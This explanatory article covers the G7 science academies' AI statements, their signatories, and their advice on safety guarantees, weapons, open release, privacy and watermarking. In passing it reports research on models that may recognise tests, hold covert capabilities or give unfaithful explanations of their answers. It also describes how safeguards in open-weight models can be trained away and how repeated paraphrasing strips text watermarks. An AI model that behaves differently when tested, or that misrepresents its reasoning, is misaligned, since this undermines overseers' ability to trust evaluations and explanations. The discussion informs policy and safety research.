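# The G7 science academies' joint statements on artificial intelligence

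## How the statements are made, and who signed them

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal forum of seven large, rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its presidency rotates every year, and the country holding it sets the agenda and hosts a summit of the heads of state and government. Since 2005, the members' national science academies have met before the summit and given the host government a few short texts of advice, which they call joint statements. As a group, the academies are called Science 7, or S7. Two of their joint statements, from 2019 and 2024, have artificial intelligence (AI) in their titles. Two more, from 2018 on the digital economy and from 2025 on data security, discuss AI at length as part of a wider subject.

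A national science academy is a body of leading researchers that represents a country's scientists abroad and advises its government, but does not make policy. Germany's academy, the Leopoldina (2025), describes its work as setting out options for action, and leaves the decisions to elected politicians.

According to Italy's science academy, the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei (2024), Britain's Royal Society began the series in 2005, when the United Kingdom held the presidency. The first two statements were on climate change and on science for African development. The Science Council of Japan's *Joint Statements*, a running list of titles and release dates, puts the texts up to 2011 under the heading "G8+". Russia belonged to the group in those years, and academies from other countries occasionally took part. The list has no entry for 2014, although the Royal Society of Canada (2026) called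 the 2026 round the 22nd in consecutive years. Apart from one-off declarations, such as those on COVID-19 and on the invasion of Ukraine, the annual meetings had produced 54 statements by the end of 2025, and three more followed in May 2026. Two of these 57 statements have AI in their titles.

The academies of the larger G20 group run a parallel series, Science 20, and their July 2024 texts include one on AI. That text is separate from the S7 statement of April 2024, though the two are easy to confuse.

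### Seven academies of different kinds

The regular members of the S7 are the Royal Society of Canada, the Académie des sciences in France, the Leopoldina in Germany, the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei in Italy, the Science Council of Japan, the Royal Society in the United Kingdom and the National Academy of Sciences in the United States. These academies differ in structure and scope. The American academy belongs to a group of private, nonprofit institutions, according to its press material. The Leopoldina dates from 1652 but has been Germany's national academy only since 2008, and its roughly 1,700 members come from more than 30 countries. The Royal Society of Canada, founded in 1882, has separate academies for the arts and humanities, the social sciences and the sciences, plus a college for newer scholars. In Britain the humanities and social sciences have their own academy, the British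 Academy, which explains an oddity in the 2024 signatures.

Japan's academy, the Science Council of Japan, was a state body until 1 October 2026. It was part of the Cabinet Office, under the prime minister's jurisdiction, but worked independently, with 210 members and about 2,000 associate members, according to its *An organization representing Japan's scientist communities*. In June 2025 parliament passed a law to make it a special public corporation, with votes from the ruling bloc and one opposition party, The Japan Times reported. On the day the change took effect, the new corporation held its first general assembly in Tokyo and elected Kazuto Kato, an emeritus professor at Osaka University, as president. Before the vote Kato promised to defend the independence and autonomy of scholarship, according to *Science Council becomes a corporation* (2026), a report in the Japanese Communist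 Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata.

Under the new law, which Japanese Law Translation outlines in English, the state keeps a role through a Cabinet Office committee that gives its opinion on how the Council evaluates its own work. The Council endorsed the AI statements of 2019, 2024 and 2025 while it was still formally part of the government it was advising. It was aware of the general problem, and at the S7 meeting in Paris in May 2026 it led a round table on academic freedom and the independence of academies, according to its summary of the meeting (Science Council of Japan, 2026).

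### From theme to handover

The host country's academy chooses the themes and convenes the meeting where the texts are settled. Mamoru Mitsuishi, then president of the Science Council of Japan, described this as the usual practice in remarks to reporters in May 2026, which the Council circulated to its members (Science Council of Japan, 2026). The host chooses within limits, since the Leopoldina describes the topics as linked to the summit agenda and needing a multilateral approach.

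Drafting takes months, and the Royal Society of Canada counted a year of preparation for the May 2025 meeting in Ottawa. The society's president, Alain-G. Gagnon, opens its booklet for the meeting, *Advancing Science for Society* (2025), with a letter thanking teams of authors and peer reviewers, a scientific oversight committee set up for the occasion, and the experts each academy had designated. He did not name the authors. None of the AI statements of 2019, 2024 and 2025 lists its writers, so a reader cannot check their fields or employers.

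The Science Council of Japan's subcommittee minutes (2026) show some of what the other academies do in the meantime. On 13 February 2026, three months before the Paris meeting, five members of the Council met on Zoom for an hour and a half. The member responsible for each theme went through the draft and reported which of Japan's comments the drafters had accepted. The group then discussed whether to send further comments on the second draft. One group seems to write the statement and decide whether to accept changes the other academies propose.

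Each academy then reviews and approves the text before the S7 adopts it, and the academies' leaders sign. An academy that disagrees can abstain, but none of the AI texts contains a reservation on any individual point. The National Academies' *Joint Science Academies Statements on Global Issues* describes the results as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". This description seems inconsistent with texts that consist largely of recommendations, including several on what governments should regulate.

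The Rome meeting of 11 and 12 April 2024 illustrates the last steps. The Lincei hosted the invitation-only meeting and gave each of that year's six statements its own session. The president of a visiting academy chaired each session, and a member of the Lincei presented the text. Mitsuishi chaired the AI session. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi of the University of Milan presented the statement, and Nicola Gatti of the Politecnico di Milano and Daniele Nardi of Sapienza University of Rome discussed it. The programme, the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei's *S7 + SSH7 Academies Meeting* (2024), lists Cesa-Bianchi only as the presenter, so it doesn't establish that he was the lead author.

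On 11 April, the first day, President Sergio Mattarella received a delegation led by the Lincei's president, Roberto Antonelli, and its vice-president, Giorgio Parisi, who presented the statements to him. The texts must have been ready by then, so discussion in the sessions can have changed them little. On 12 April the academies officially presented the statements to Ambassador Elisabetta Belloni, Italy's G7 sherpa, at Palazzo Corsini, the Lincei's seat. A sherpa prepares the summit on the leader's behalf and negotiates its texts with the other members' sherpas. That made Belloni a more useful recipient for the summit than Mattarella, who is Italy's head of state and does not run its government.

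Other hosts have arranged the handover differently. In Ottawa, the academies presented their texts to the Government of Canada on 8 May 2025. The delegates included Canada's chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and a senior policy analyst from the government's summit staff, but no minister. In Paris, the academies gave the 2026 statements to President Emmanuel Macron in person on 19 May. The Royal Society of Canada reported that the texts then went to the governments of all the G7 countries through the sherpas.

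An academy may also call on its own head of government. Mitsuishi and his vice-president, Junko Hibiya, handed the 2025 statements to Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba on 12 June 2025, the day after parliament passed the law that ended the Council's status as a state body (Science Council of Japan, 2025). On 12 June 2026 they gave that year's statements to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi (Science Council of Japan, 2026). Both summits opened on 15 June, and three days is very little time to alter texts that sherpas negotiate over months. The 2025 visit seems to have been mainly a courtesy, as the title of the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Courtesy Call from the Representatives of the G-Science Academy* (2025) suggests. If the advice has any effect on a summit, it is more likely to come through the earlier handover to the host. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a global network of academies,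 examined whether it has any effect by comparing the academies' statements with the leaders' declarations.

### The AI statements and their signatories

| Year | Host academy | Title | Date | Recommendations | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Royal Society of Canada | Realizing Our Digital Future | 31 May 2018 | – | – |
| 2019 | Académie des sciences | Artificial intelligence and society | 6 May 2019 | 8 | 7 academies, no presidents' names |
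| 2024 | Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei | Artificial intelligence and society | 12 April 2024 | 12 | 8 academies, with presidents' names |
| 2025 | Royal Society of Canada | Advanced technologies and data security | 8 May 2025 | 11 | 7 academies, with presidents' names |

The title and date of the 2018 statement come from the Science Council of Japan's list, which does not include recommendations or signatories, so those entries are dashes. An academy's listing of a statement on its website is not safe evidence that it signed, since the Royal Society and the American academy both list the 2025 statement on migration and neither endorsed it. The 2018 statement's link to the later AI texts is clear enough, though, because in 2019 the academies referred to this Ottawa text as having already dealt with education, skills and fair access to the benefits of AI.

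The Science Council's copy of the G7 Science Academies' 2019 text ends with a list of seven academies and their countries but no personal names, so it is uncertain which people signed. The same seven academies usually take part, and the Royal Society's *G7 science academics call for action on public trust in science* (2019) attributes the recommendations to "the seven academies". Venki Ramakrishnan, the Royal Society's president at the time, spoke for the statements in that press release, but this does not show that he signed them. The count of eight recommendations follows the executive summary. On the Leopoldina's web page for the Académie des sciences' *Artificial intelligence and society* (2019), the last recommendation is split into three bullet points, so counting the bullets there gives ten.

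The G7 Science Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024) ends with eight names: Alain Fischer for the Académie des sciences, Gerald Haug for the Leopoldina, Gagnon for the Royal Society of Canada, Marcia McNutt for the National Academy of Sciences, Adrian Smith for the Royal Society, Mitsuishi for the Science Council of Japan, Antonelli for the Lincei, and Julia Black for the British Academy.

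The extra signature is Black's. The Lincei had widened the meeting to the social sciences and humanities, as it had when it hosted the G20 academies in 2021, and called it S7+SSH7. Only the United Kingdom sent two academies to Rome, because the Royal Society does not cover the humanities. Several of the other academies, including the Canadian and Japanese ones, already have humanities scholars as members. The statement recommends that governments draw on the humanities and social sciences when they decide how to govern AI. The seven science academies had made much the same point on their own in 2019, so the recommendation may not be due to the wider meeting.

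In 2025 the British Academy was absent again, and "the role of Social Sciences" was on the agenda of the academies' closed meeting in Ottawa. Gagnon, McNutt, Smith, Mitsuishi and Antonelli signed the technology statement, as they had the AI statement a year earlier. Françoise Combes replaced Fischer as the signatory for France, and Bettina Rockenbach replaced Haug for Germany. Rockenbach had taken office only in March, when much of the drafting must have been over. The table uses the date on the Leopoldina's page for the G7 Science Academies' *Advanced Technologies and Data Security* (2025), which is also the day of the handover in Ottawa. The Science Council of Japan dates the release to 13 May.

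Rockenbach also sat on the Ottawa panel about the statement, with Hibiya. Raouf Boutaba, a fellow of the Royal Society of Canada, moderated. The panel had an hour on the morning of 7 May to discuss what was happening on the topic in each academy and country. As in Rome, the session was for discussing the statement, not drafting it.

The Ottawa meeting produced three statements, yet the Royal Society's *G7 science academies release 2025 statements on advancing science for society* (2025) announced that the Society had signed two. Both notices are correct. Under the third statement, on sustainable migration, stand only the names of the Canadian, French, Italian and Japanese presidents, and below them a line records that the Leopoldina, the National Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society abstained. The academies gave no reason there. The Royal Society describes such abstentions as exceptional.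 (A fourth text, the Ottawa Declaration on academic freedom and research integrity, came out separately on 2 June, and the Royal Society's *G7 science academies issue joint statement* (2025) presents it as the work of all the G7 academies.)

The abstentions make the signatures on the AI statements somewhat better evidence of agreement. If every academy signed whatever the host proposed, seven signatures would be no better evidence than one. But three academies refused to sign another statement in the same week that they signed the one on advanced technologies, so their signatures were not automatic. It is hard to tell how strong this evidence is, because an academy that dislikes one of eleven recommendations must either accept it or refuse to endorse the other ten, and most would presumably accept it.

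### Statements in which AI is a side matter

AI also appears in S7 statements on other subjects. It is a minor topic in the academies' statements on brain research, released in April 2016 under Japan's presidency, and on digital health, released in May 2020 under the US presidency.

The three statements of 2026 deal with large satellite constellations, the Arctic and brain health, and none is about AI. The Royal Society signed all three, according to its *G7 science academies release 2026 statements on addressing global challenges* (2026). In the brain health statement, the academies count AI among the advances that open new opportunities for research. They also propose an investment programme that would include support for using AI to combine data across borders, according to *Seven National Academies of Science Summit in Paris* (2026), an article from Japan's science and technology agency,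 JST. The S7's most recent advice on governing AI therefore dates from May 2025. The National Academy of Sciences will host the next round in 2027 and choose its themes.

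## What they ask for on safety, weapons and open release

In 2019 the academies suggested that some uses of AI might need proof of safety. By 2024 they expected "formal safety guarantees" for any system capable enough to threaten human control. They did not define the term, and their own translations of it suggest different meanings.

### From provable systems to red lines

In their 2019 statement, the G7 science academies recommended that AI be safe and secure, and added that applications involving "human vulnerability" may require "provably correct systems". They were most specific about robots, writing that robot design requires software certification and formal verification because robots increasingly share space with people. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification. Engineers had used it for decades on processors and railway signalling,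 so the request was modest. For systems that keep changing with the data they encounter, the academies asked only that their output be monitored, since such systems can drift in unwanted ways.

The 2024 demand depends instead on how powerful a system is, whatever its use. As systems become more capable and present greater risks to human control, the G7 Science Academies wrote, "formal safety guarantees will be required" before deployment. The academies set no threshold and did not say who would judge whether a guarantee is good enough.

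The academies came closer to an answer in a recommendation about cooperation and staff exchanges between companies and public bodies. They wrote that this works best when society "draws the red lines of what is acceptable or not" through regulators and democratic processes, and developers take on the burden of demonstrating that their systems do not cross them. They gave no examples of red lines. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because a system that nobody understands well goes on sale if a regulator has to prove it dangerous, but stays in the laboratory if the developer has to prove it safe. Drug companies already carry this burden and meet it with clinical trials, so demonstrating safety need not mean giving a mathematical proof.

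The academies' 2025 statement on advanced technologies and data security lists loss of control among the risks of AI. It cites the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Those experts used the term for hypothetical scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and they reported wide disagreement about how likely this is. The academies also invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that governments need not wait for scientific certainty before acting where harm could be serious or irreversible. The principle suits a risk on which experts disagree, but it is less help to a regulator deciding when to lift a restriction, because it sets no standard for how much evidence is enough.

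The 2024 statement also includes a point on alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. Most of the point concerns collaboration across sectors, cultural diversity and near-term risks to vulnerable groups. Its most concrete request is that the economic and social costs of alignment be transparent and considered in decisions about when and how to use AI. Alignment has costs because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones, and testing delays a release. Publishing the costs could expose a company that skimped on safety, but it could equally give the company an argument for skimping. The academies did not discuss which they expected.

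### Two readings of "formal"

In English, "formal" can mean mathematical or official, so a formal guarantee could be a theorem that a developer proves about its system, or a certification by a responsible body that the system is safe enough.

The French courtesy version, the G7 science academies' *Intelligence artificielle et société* (2024), has "garanties de sécurité formelles", and the Italian one, the G7 science academies' *Intelligenza Artificiale e società* (2024), has "garanzie di sicurezza formali". Both adjectives have the same two senses as the English "formal", but the provisional Japanese translation has 公的保証, a public or official guarantee. Japanese has another word for the mathematical sense, 形式的, which appears in the usual term for formal verification, so the translator seems to have understood the phrase as an official assurance. The Japanese sentence is also softer, predicting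 that people will come to expect such guarantees. A provisional translation may record only one translator's understanding, but Japanese officials were most likely to read this version.

The next sentence of the English text also supports the official reading. In it, the academies call for strict standards for verifying requirements, for validation and testing, and for monitoring after deployment, ideally by independent bodies. A certification scheme does roughly this. The sentence isn't conclusive, though, because engineers who prove software correct usually test it as well.

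But "formal guarantee" is a technical term in computer science, and the same seven academies had written of "provably correct systems" five years earlier. The Italian version of the red-lines passage also suggests the stricter reading. In English, developers must demonstrate that their systems "do not cross" the lines, and in Italian that they will never ("mai") cross them. Tests can only show that a system stayed within the lines during the tests, so demonstrating that it always will requires something much more like a proof.

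On balance, the official reading fits the 2024 text better. But a government could adopt either reading in good faith, and under the mathematical one, nobody could deploy a general-purpose AI system today.

### What a proof would need

A warehouse cart drives towards a box at 2 metres per second. The *specification* is that the cart never touches the box. The *model of the surroundings* assumes the following: the box stands still, the distance sensor is exact, the controller reads it every tenth of a second, the brakes slow the cart by 2 metres per second every second, and the cart starts more than 1 metre away. The cart needs 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop, and it rolls 0.2 metres between readings. The controller's one rule is therefore to brake as soon as the sensor reads 1.2 metres or less.

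The proof goes from one reading to the next. Suppose the cart is more than 1 metre from the box at some reading. If it is more than 1.2 metres away, it rolls on for 0.2 metres and is still more than 1 metre away at the next reading. Otherwise, it brakes and stops within 1 metre, before reaching the box. Since the cart starts more than 1 metre away, it never touches the box. The proof covers every starting distance and every run, which no number of test drives could do.

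If water on the floor makes the brakes work half as well, the cart needs 2 metres to stop. It begins braking 1.2 metres or less from the box, so it hits the box. The proof contains no mistake, but it covers only a dry floor.

A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots and coding agents, lacks even the first ingredient, a precise condition to prove. "Never touch the box" is a condition on one measurable distance, but nobody has written a comparable condition for "do no harm" that covers answers to medical questions, computer code and business advice. An explanation of a chemical reaction that is harmless when given to a student can be dangerous when given to a poisoner, so the condition can't be about the text alone. It has to cover what people will do with the text, and the model of the surroundings would then have to include those people. Developers can still prove narrower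 things, such as that a piece of software the AI produced, or the program that keeps the AI off the internet, meets its specification.

In May 2024, a month after the Rome meeting, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed extending this approach to powerful AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their three components, which correspond to the parts of the cart example, are a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that issues a proof certificate others can check. For instance, the AI might propose a plan, and a separate gatekeeper would allow the plan only if it had a certificate. The guarantee could be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. The world model could include uncertainty about how the world works, and AI systems could help build it.

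Andrew Dickson replied in August 2024, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, where the dangers are. He argued that researchers will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of that world over short periods. He added that a proof about a physical machine is hard to audit from a distance, since someone has to inspect the machine to see whether it matches the description.

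The disagreement is about whether anyone can write a good enough world model where it matters most. The proposal looks plausible for a power grid, where engineers already have detailed models, but much less so for a system that talks to millions of strangers. AI systems have become far better at writing machine-checked proofs since 2024, which weakens the old objection that proofs take too much labour. It does little to answer Dickson's objection, because faster proving would not have revealed that the wet floor was missing from the model.

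### What a developer offers in late 2026

A leading developer today offers an argument that the risk is small. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a detailed example. The American company published the 186-page report, which covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, on 14 August. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the section on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as more formalised than the other two.

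Even in this section, Anthropic argues from eight claims, most of them graded by likelihood, rather than giving a formal mathematical proof. It considers models "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. It considers severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice "very unlikely", partly because of experience with earlier models. If such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm. Anthropic also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence. It rated the overall risk low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

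METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, though only as their best guess. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

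Whether Anthropic's case is sufficient depends on the standard of proof. It passes if it only has to show that its conclusion is more likely than not. But the academies proposed that developers must demonstrate safety, and a reviewer who agrees with the conclusion but not with the evidence for it has not seen a demonstration. Limited capability also becomes a weaker reason with each new model, and the academies' demand was about systems becoming more capable.

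The review was also less independent than the academies' text envisages. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic later announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, however.

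It also determines what happens if the evidence falls short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A developer in this position has agreed to argue that its models are safe, but not to slow down or stop unilaterally if it fails to show that they are.

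### Autonomous weapons

The academies gave their clearest advice on weapons in 2019. They asked that "the relevant UN body" consider international undertakings to limit the risks of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. They noted that some organisations wanted a ban like those on chemical and biological weapons, but that a ban would need a precise definition of weapons and autonomy. This is a serious obstacle because warships already carry guns that fire on incoming missiles automatically, since a human would react too slowly, and few navies would give them up. Failing a ban, the academies wanted a guarantee that every such weapon complies with international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. They also wanted armies to fit these weapons into existing command structures, so that specific people remain legally accountable.

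In 2024 the academies repeated, in much the same words, their fears of a lower threshold for conflict, an arms race, and misuse by rogue regimes or terrorists. They reported that some people advocate a ban while others seek strict regulation with human oversight, but did not choose between them. Supporters of a ban argue that no machine should decide to kill a person, and that nobody can properly answer for it when it does. Supporters of regulation reply that the main military powers would never join a ban, and that more precise weapons might spare civilians. It was reasonable not to settle this, but the academies also stopped making their own 2019 recommendation of human accountability, and presented human oversight only as something "others" sought. They called for "quick action by society" and no longer mentioned the UN. The 2025 statement mentions AI targeting only as an example of harm.

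The UN body is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which decides by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Before its conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries outside the G7 (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The proposal failed, and on 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to start in 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the block on formal negotiations to Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames the weak result on opposition from both Russia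 and the United States, and adds that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures would be binding.

In 2019 the academies asked a UN body to consider limits, and it is still considering them. Max Tegmark, a machine learning researcher who campaigns for a treaty, complained that this was the 14th year of talking.

### Open release

Open release means publishing an AI model so that anyone can download and run it. The academies call this open-sourcing, though developers often publish only the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. In 2024 the academies said that open datasets are generally a public good if well curated and free of copyright problems, but that large open models involve a trade-off between benefits to groups such as public-sector researchers and small developers, and risks of misuse that fall on the public. They concluded that decisions to allow or restrict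 the open release of powerful systems must be subject to democratic oversight, and that the safety rules for closed systems must also apply to open ones. In 2025 they repeated both conclusions and called for public funding for open-source work.

There is a good case for open release. Outside researchers can examine a model directly instead of relying on its developer's account. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere, and a small firm can adapt it without depending on a supplier that may raise its prices.

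The main argument against open release is that nobody can recall a published model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair a fault or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can't control the copies, and anyone with moderate skill can train the safeguards away. A government can later permit a release it has delayed, but it can't undo one it permitted too early. This is a strong argument for caution with the most capable models, but it has little force for weaker ones, whose misuse would add nothing to what criminals can already do.

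Equal rules are easier to apply to testing before release than to monitoring after deployment, which the academies also want. A developer that has published its weights cannot see who is running them or for what. Regulators who enforced a monitoring rule literally would prohibit most open releases of powerful models, but exempting those releases would make the rules unequal. The sensible reading is probably that open and closed systems should be equally safe, which would require open developers to do more before they publish because they can do so little afterwards.

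A developer can, for instance, leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This protects more than training the model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in the model. The protection is still partial, since someone with the weights could train the model on the missing material, and it makes the model less useful to people who defend computer systems, who need the same knowledge as attackers. National rules also have limited reach, because G7 parliaments can regulate how domestic companies use a foreign model but have little say in whether a developer abroad publishes it.

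## What they ask for on data, generated content, work and energy

Much of the academies' advice concerns people who never chose to use AI, such as loan applicants rejected by a bank's software. This advice begins with the G7 Academies of Science's *Realizing Our Digital Future* (2018), which proposes six principles for the digital economy: inclusion and access, information literacy, quality of tools and standards, democratic governance, employment and training, and ethics. Most of these are too general to test, but *Realizing Our Digital Future* specifically asks developers to make machine learning algorithms "interpretable by non-specialists and thus open to public scrutiny".

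### Explanation and appeal

In 2018 the academies worried about algorithms that shortlist job candidates, score people's risk and set online prices. Some such algorithms are easy to understand. If a bank adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments, an applicant can check the sum. But a deep learning system learns from examples and stores the result as millions or billions of numbers, and even its developers can't tell from them why it reached a decision. Taken literally, the academies' demand would have ruled out the most capable systems of the day, though elsewhere in the same text they admit that such systems are difficult to explain and may need other forms of accountability.

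In 2019 the G7 science academies said that people affected by an important decision should get sufficient information and be able to challenge it, for instance by refusing a treatment or lodging an appeal. They acknowledged that the best-performing systems are often the hardest to explain, and wanted developers to be open about this trade-off. They also thought a diagnosis without an explanation was unlikely to be acceptable. That is debatable, since doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without fully knowing how it works, because trials show that it does. The right to challenge is the stronger part of the recommendation, since a loan officer can reconsider an application from the beginning even if nobody knows why the software refused it.

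In 2024 the G7 science academies added a request for legally required documentation, so that users understand what a system can do, where it fails and what it is suitable for. They also asked for redress and "algorithmic recourse", which means telling people what would change a decision about them. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that the same application would have succeeded with an income of €31,000 instead of €28,000. The bank can find this out by rerunning the application with different figures, without understanding how the model works internally.

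The EU's AI Act sets documentation duties of this kind for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

A chatbot's explanation of its answer may not give the real reason for it, so the 2018 demand is harder to meet than chatbots' fluent, plain-language explanations make it look. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which models saw a series of example questions whose correct option was always (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions, even where it was wrong, and gave plausible arguments for it that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. A non-specialist could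 find such an explanation convincing and drop a justified appeal.

### Privacy and representative data

The academies' 2019 advice on data was mostly about quality, bias and access, including rules on when banks, insurers and employers may see confidential records. In 2024 they added that users need to know how their data will be used and how long a company will keep it. In 2025 they warned that replacing names with codes is often not enough and that differential privacy is needed.

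The warning is correct. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20 and compared it with hospital records from which a state agency had removed the names. Only one record matched the state governor's birth date, sex and postcode.

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A procedure M has privacy parameter ε if, for every set S of possible results,

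P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, changing one person's record barely changes how likely the result is, so the result reveals little about that person.

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they have ever taken illegal drugs. Each person privately tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has taken drugs therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4, so nobody can be sure from a "yes" that the person has taken drugs. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one group as from the other, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

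The share of the group whose true answer is "yes" can still be estimated. If that share is p, the expected share of "yes" replies is 1/4 + p/2. If 40% say "yes", the estimate of p is 2 × (0.40 − 0.25), or 30%.

The coin tosses make this estimate less precise. For 1,000 people, it is within about 5 percentage points of their true share 19 times out of 20, but for a minority group of 50 the margin grows to about 24 points. This illustrates a conflict that the academies identified in 2025 between representative data and confidentiality. A developer needs good data about small groups to check that a system works for them, but members of these groups are the easiest to identify in a dataset, and the noise that protects them makes it harder to tell whether the system treats them badly.

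The conflict is smaller if the 50 people trust a statistics office with their true answers and the office adds noise only to the total it publishes. For the same ε, the error is then no more than about 3 people 19 times out of 20, compared with about 12 with the coin tosses. However, the office now holds the confidential answers.

EU law has gone in this direction. Under the 2026 regulation, companies may in exceptional cases use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for such limits in January, the National Law Review reported. The article lists pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) among the required safeguards and does not mention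 differential privacy. That omission matters less than it may seem to, because differential privacy protects what an organisation publishes, while a bias check inside a company needs the real values.

The privacy protection that the academies call "needed" considerably reduces performance when applied to AI models themselves. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy, and reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. That loss of performance may be acceptable for a model trained on hospital records, but few developers would accept it for a general chatbot.

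### Generated content and copyright

In 2024 the academies recommended "legally enforced standards for AI-generated content" and asked developers and platforms to consider systems that record where content comes from. A year later they called watermarks brittle and wanted more work on verifiable provenance.

A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known version for text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each choice, the method uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a favoured one. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured tokens.

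If a watermark favours half the vocabulary at each token, a person writing 200 tokens will use about 100 favoured ones by chance, and a watermarked model perhaps 130. Human text reaches 130 less than once in 50,000 times, so a count that high is strong evidence of a watermark. If someone then rewords the text so that half the tokens no longer carry the signal, the count falls to about 115, which roughly one human text in 50 reaches. A university that used this threshold on 10,000 honest essays would accuse about 200 students. Short texts provide weaker evidence. In a text of 20 tokens, the same 65% is 13 favoured tokens, which about one human text in eight reaches.

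Better designs help, but there seems to be a limit. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), described an attack that needs no key. The attacker makes a small random change, keeps it if the text is still good, and repeats until little of the original wording is left. They proved that, under fairly natural assumptions, no watermark survives this attack. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) found that no existing method met all four of the AI Act's criteria (effective, interoperable, robust and reliable).

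The EU nevertheless requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and to those already on the market since 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine for most large companies as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to meeting this duty, largely supports the academies' doubts. It says that in most cases no single technique is enough, so companies that sign it must normally use two. The first is metadata, a digitally signed note attached to the file, which is hard to forge but is lost when someone takes a screenshot. The second is an imperceptible watermark, which can survive the screenshot. Text that a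 user copies out of a chatbot can't carry metadata, so it has only the watermark. The code exempts very short text, says that detection may be less reliable for text not much longer than 200 tokens, and allows companies to restrict text detectors to verified experts.

It is too early to know how well companies comply. Before the duty took effect, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately.

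Verifiable provenance, the academies' preferred direction, can also start from genuine content. A camera or a newsroom signs a photograph, and anyone can later check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. This approach handles missing marks better, because a photograph that loses its signature is merely unverified. If only AI images carry marks, people will take one for real once its mark has been stripped. A signature doesn't rule out a staged scene, and it helps only if software preserves it. According to the press standards body IPTC (2026), the EU code has signatories keep existing metadata when their systems transform a file, as far as technically feasible.

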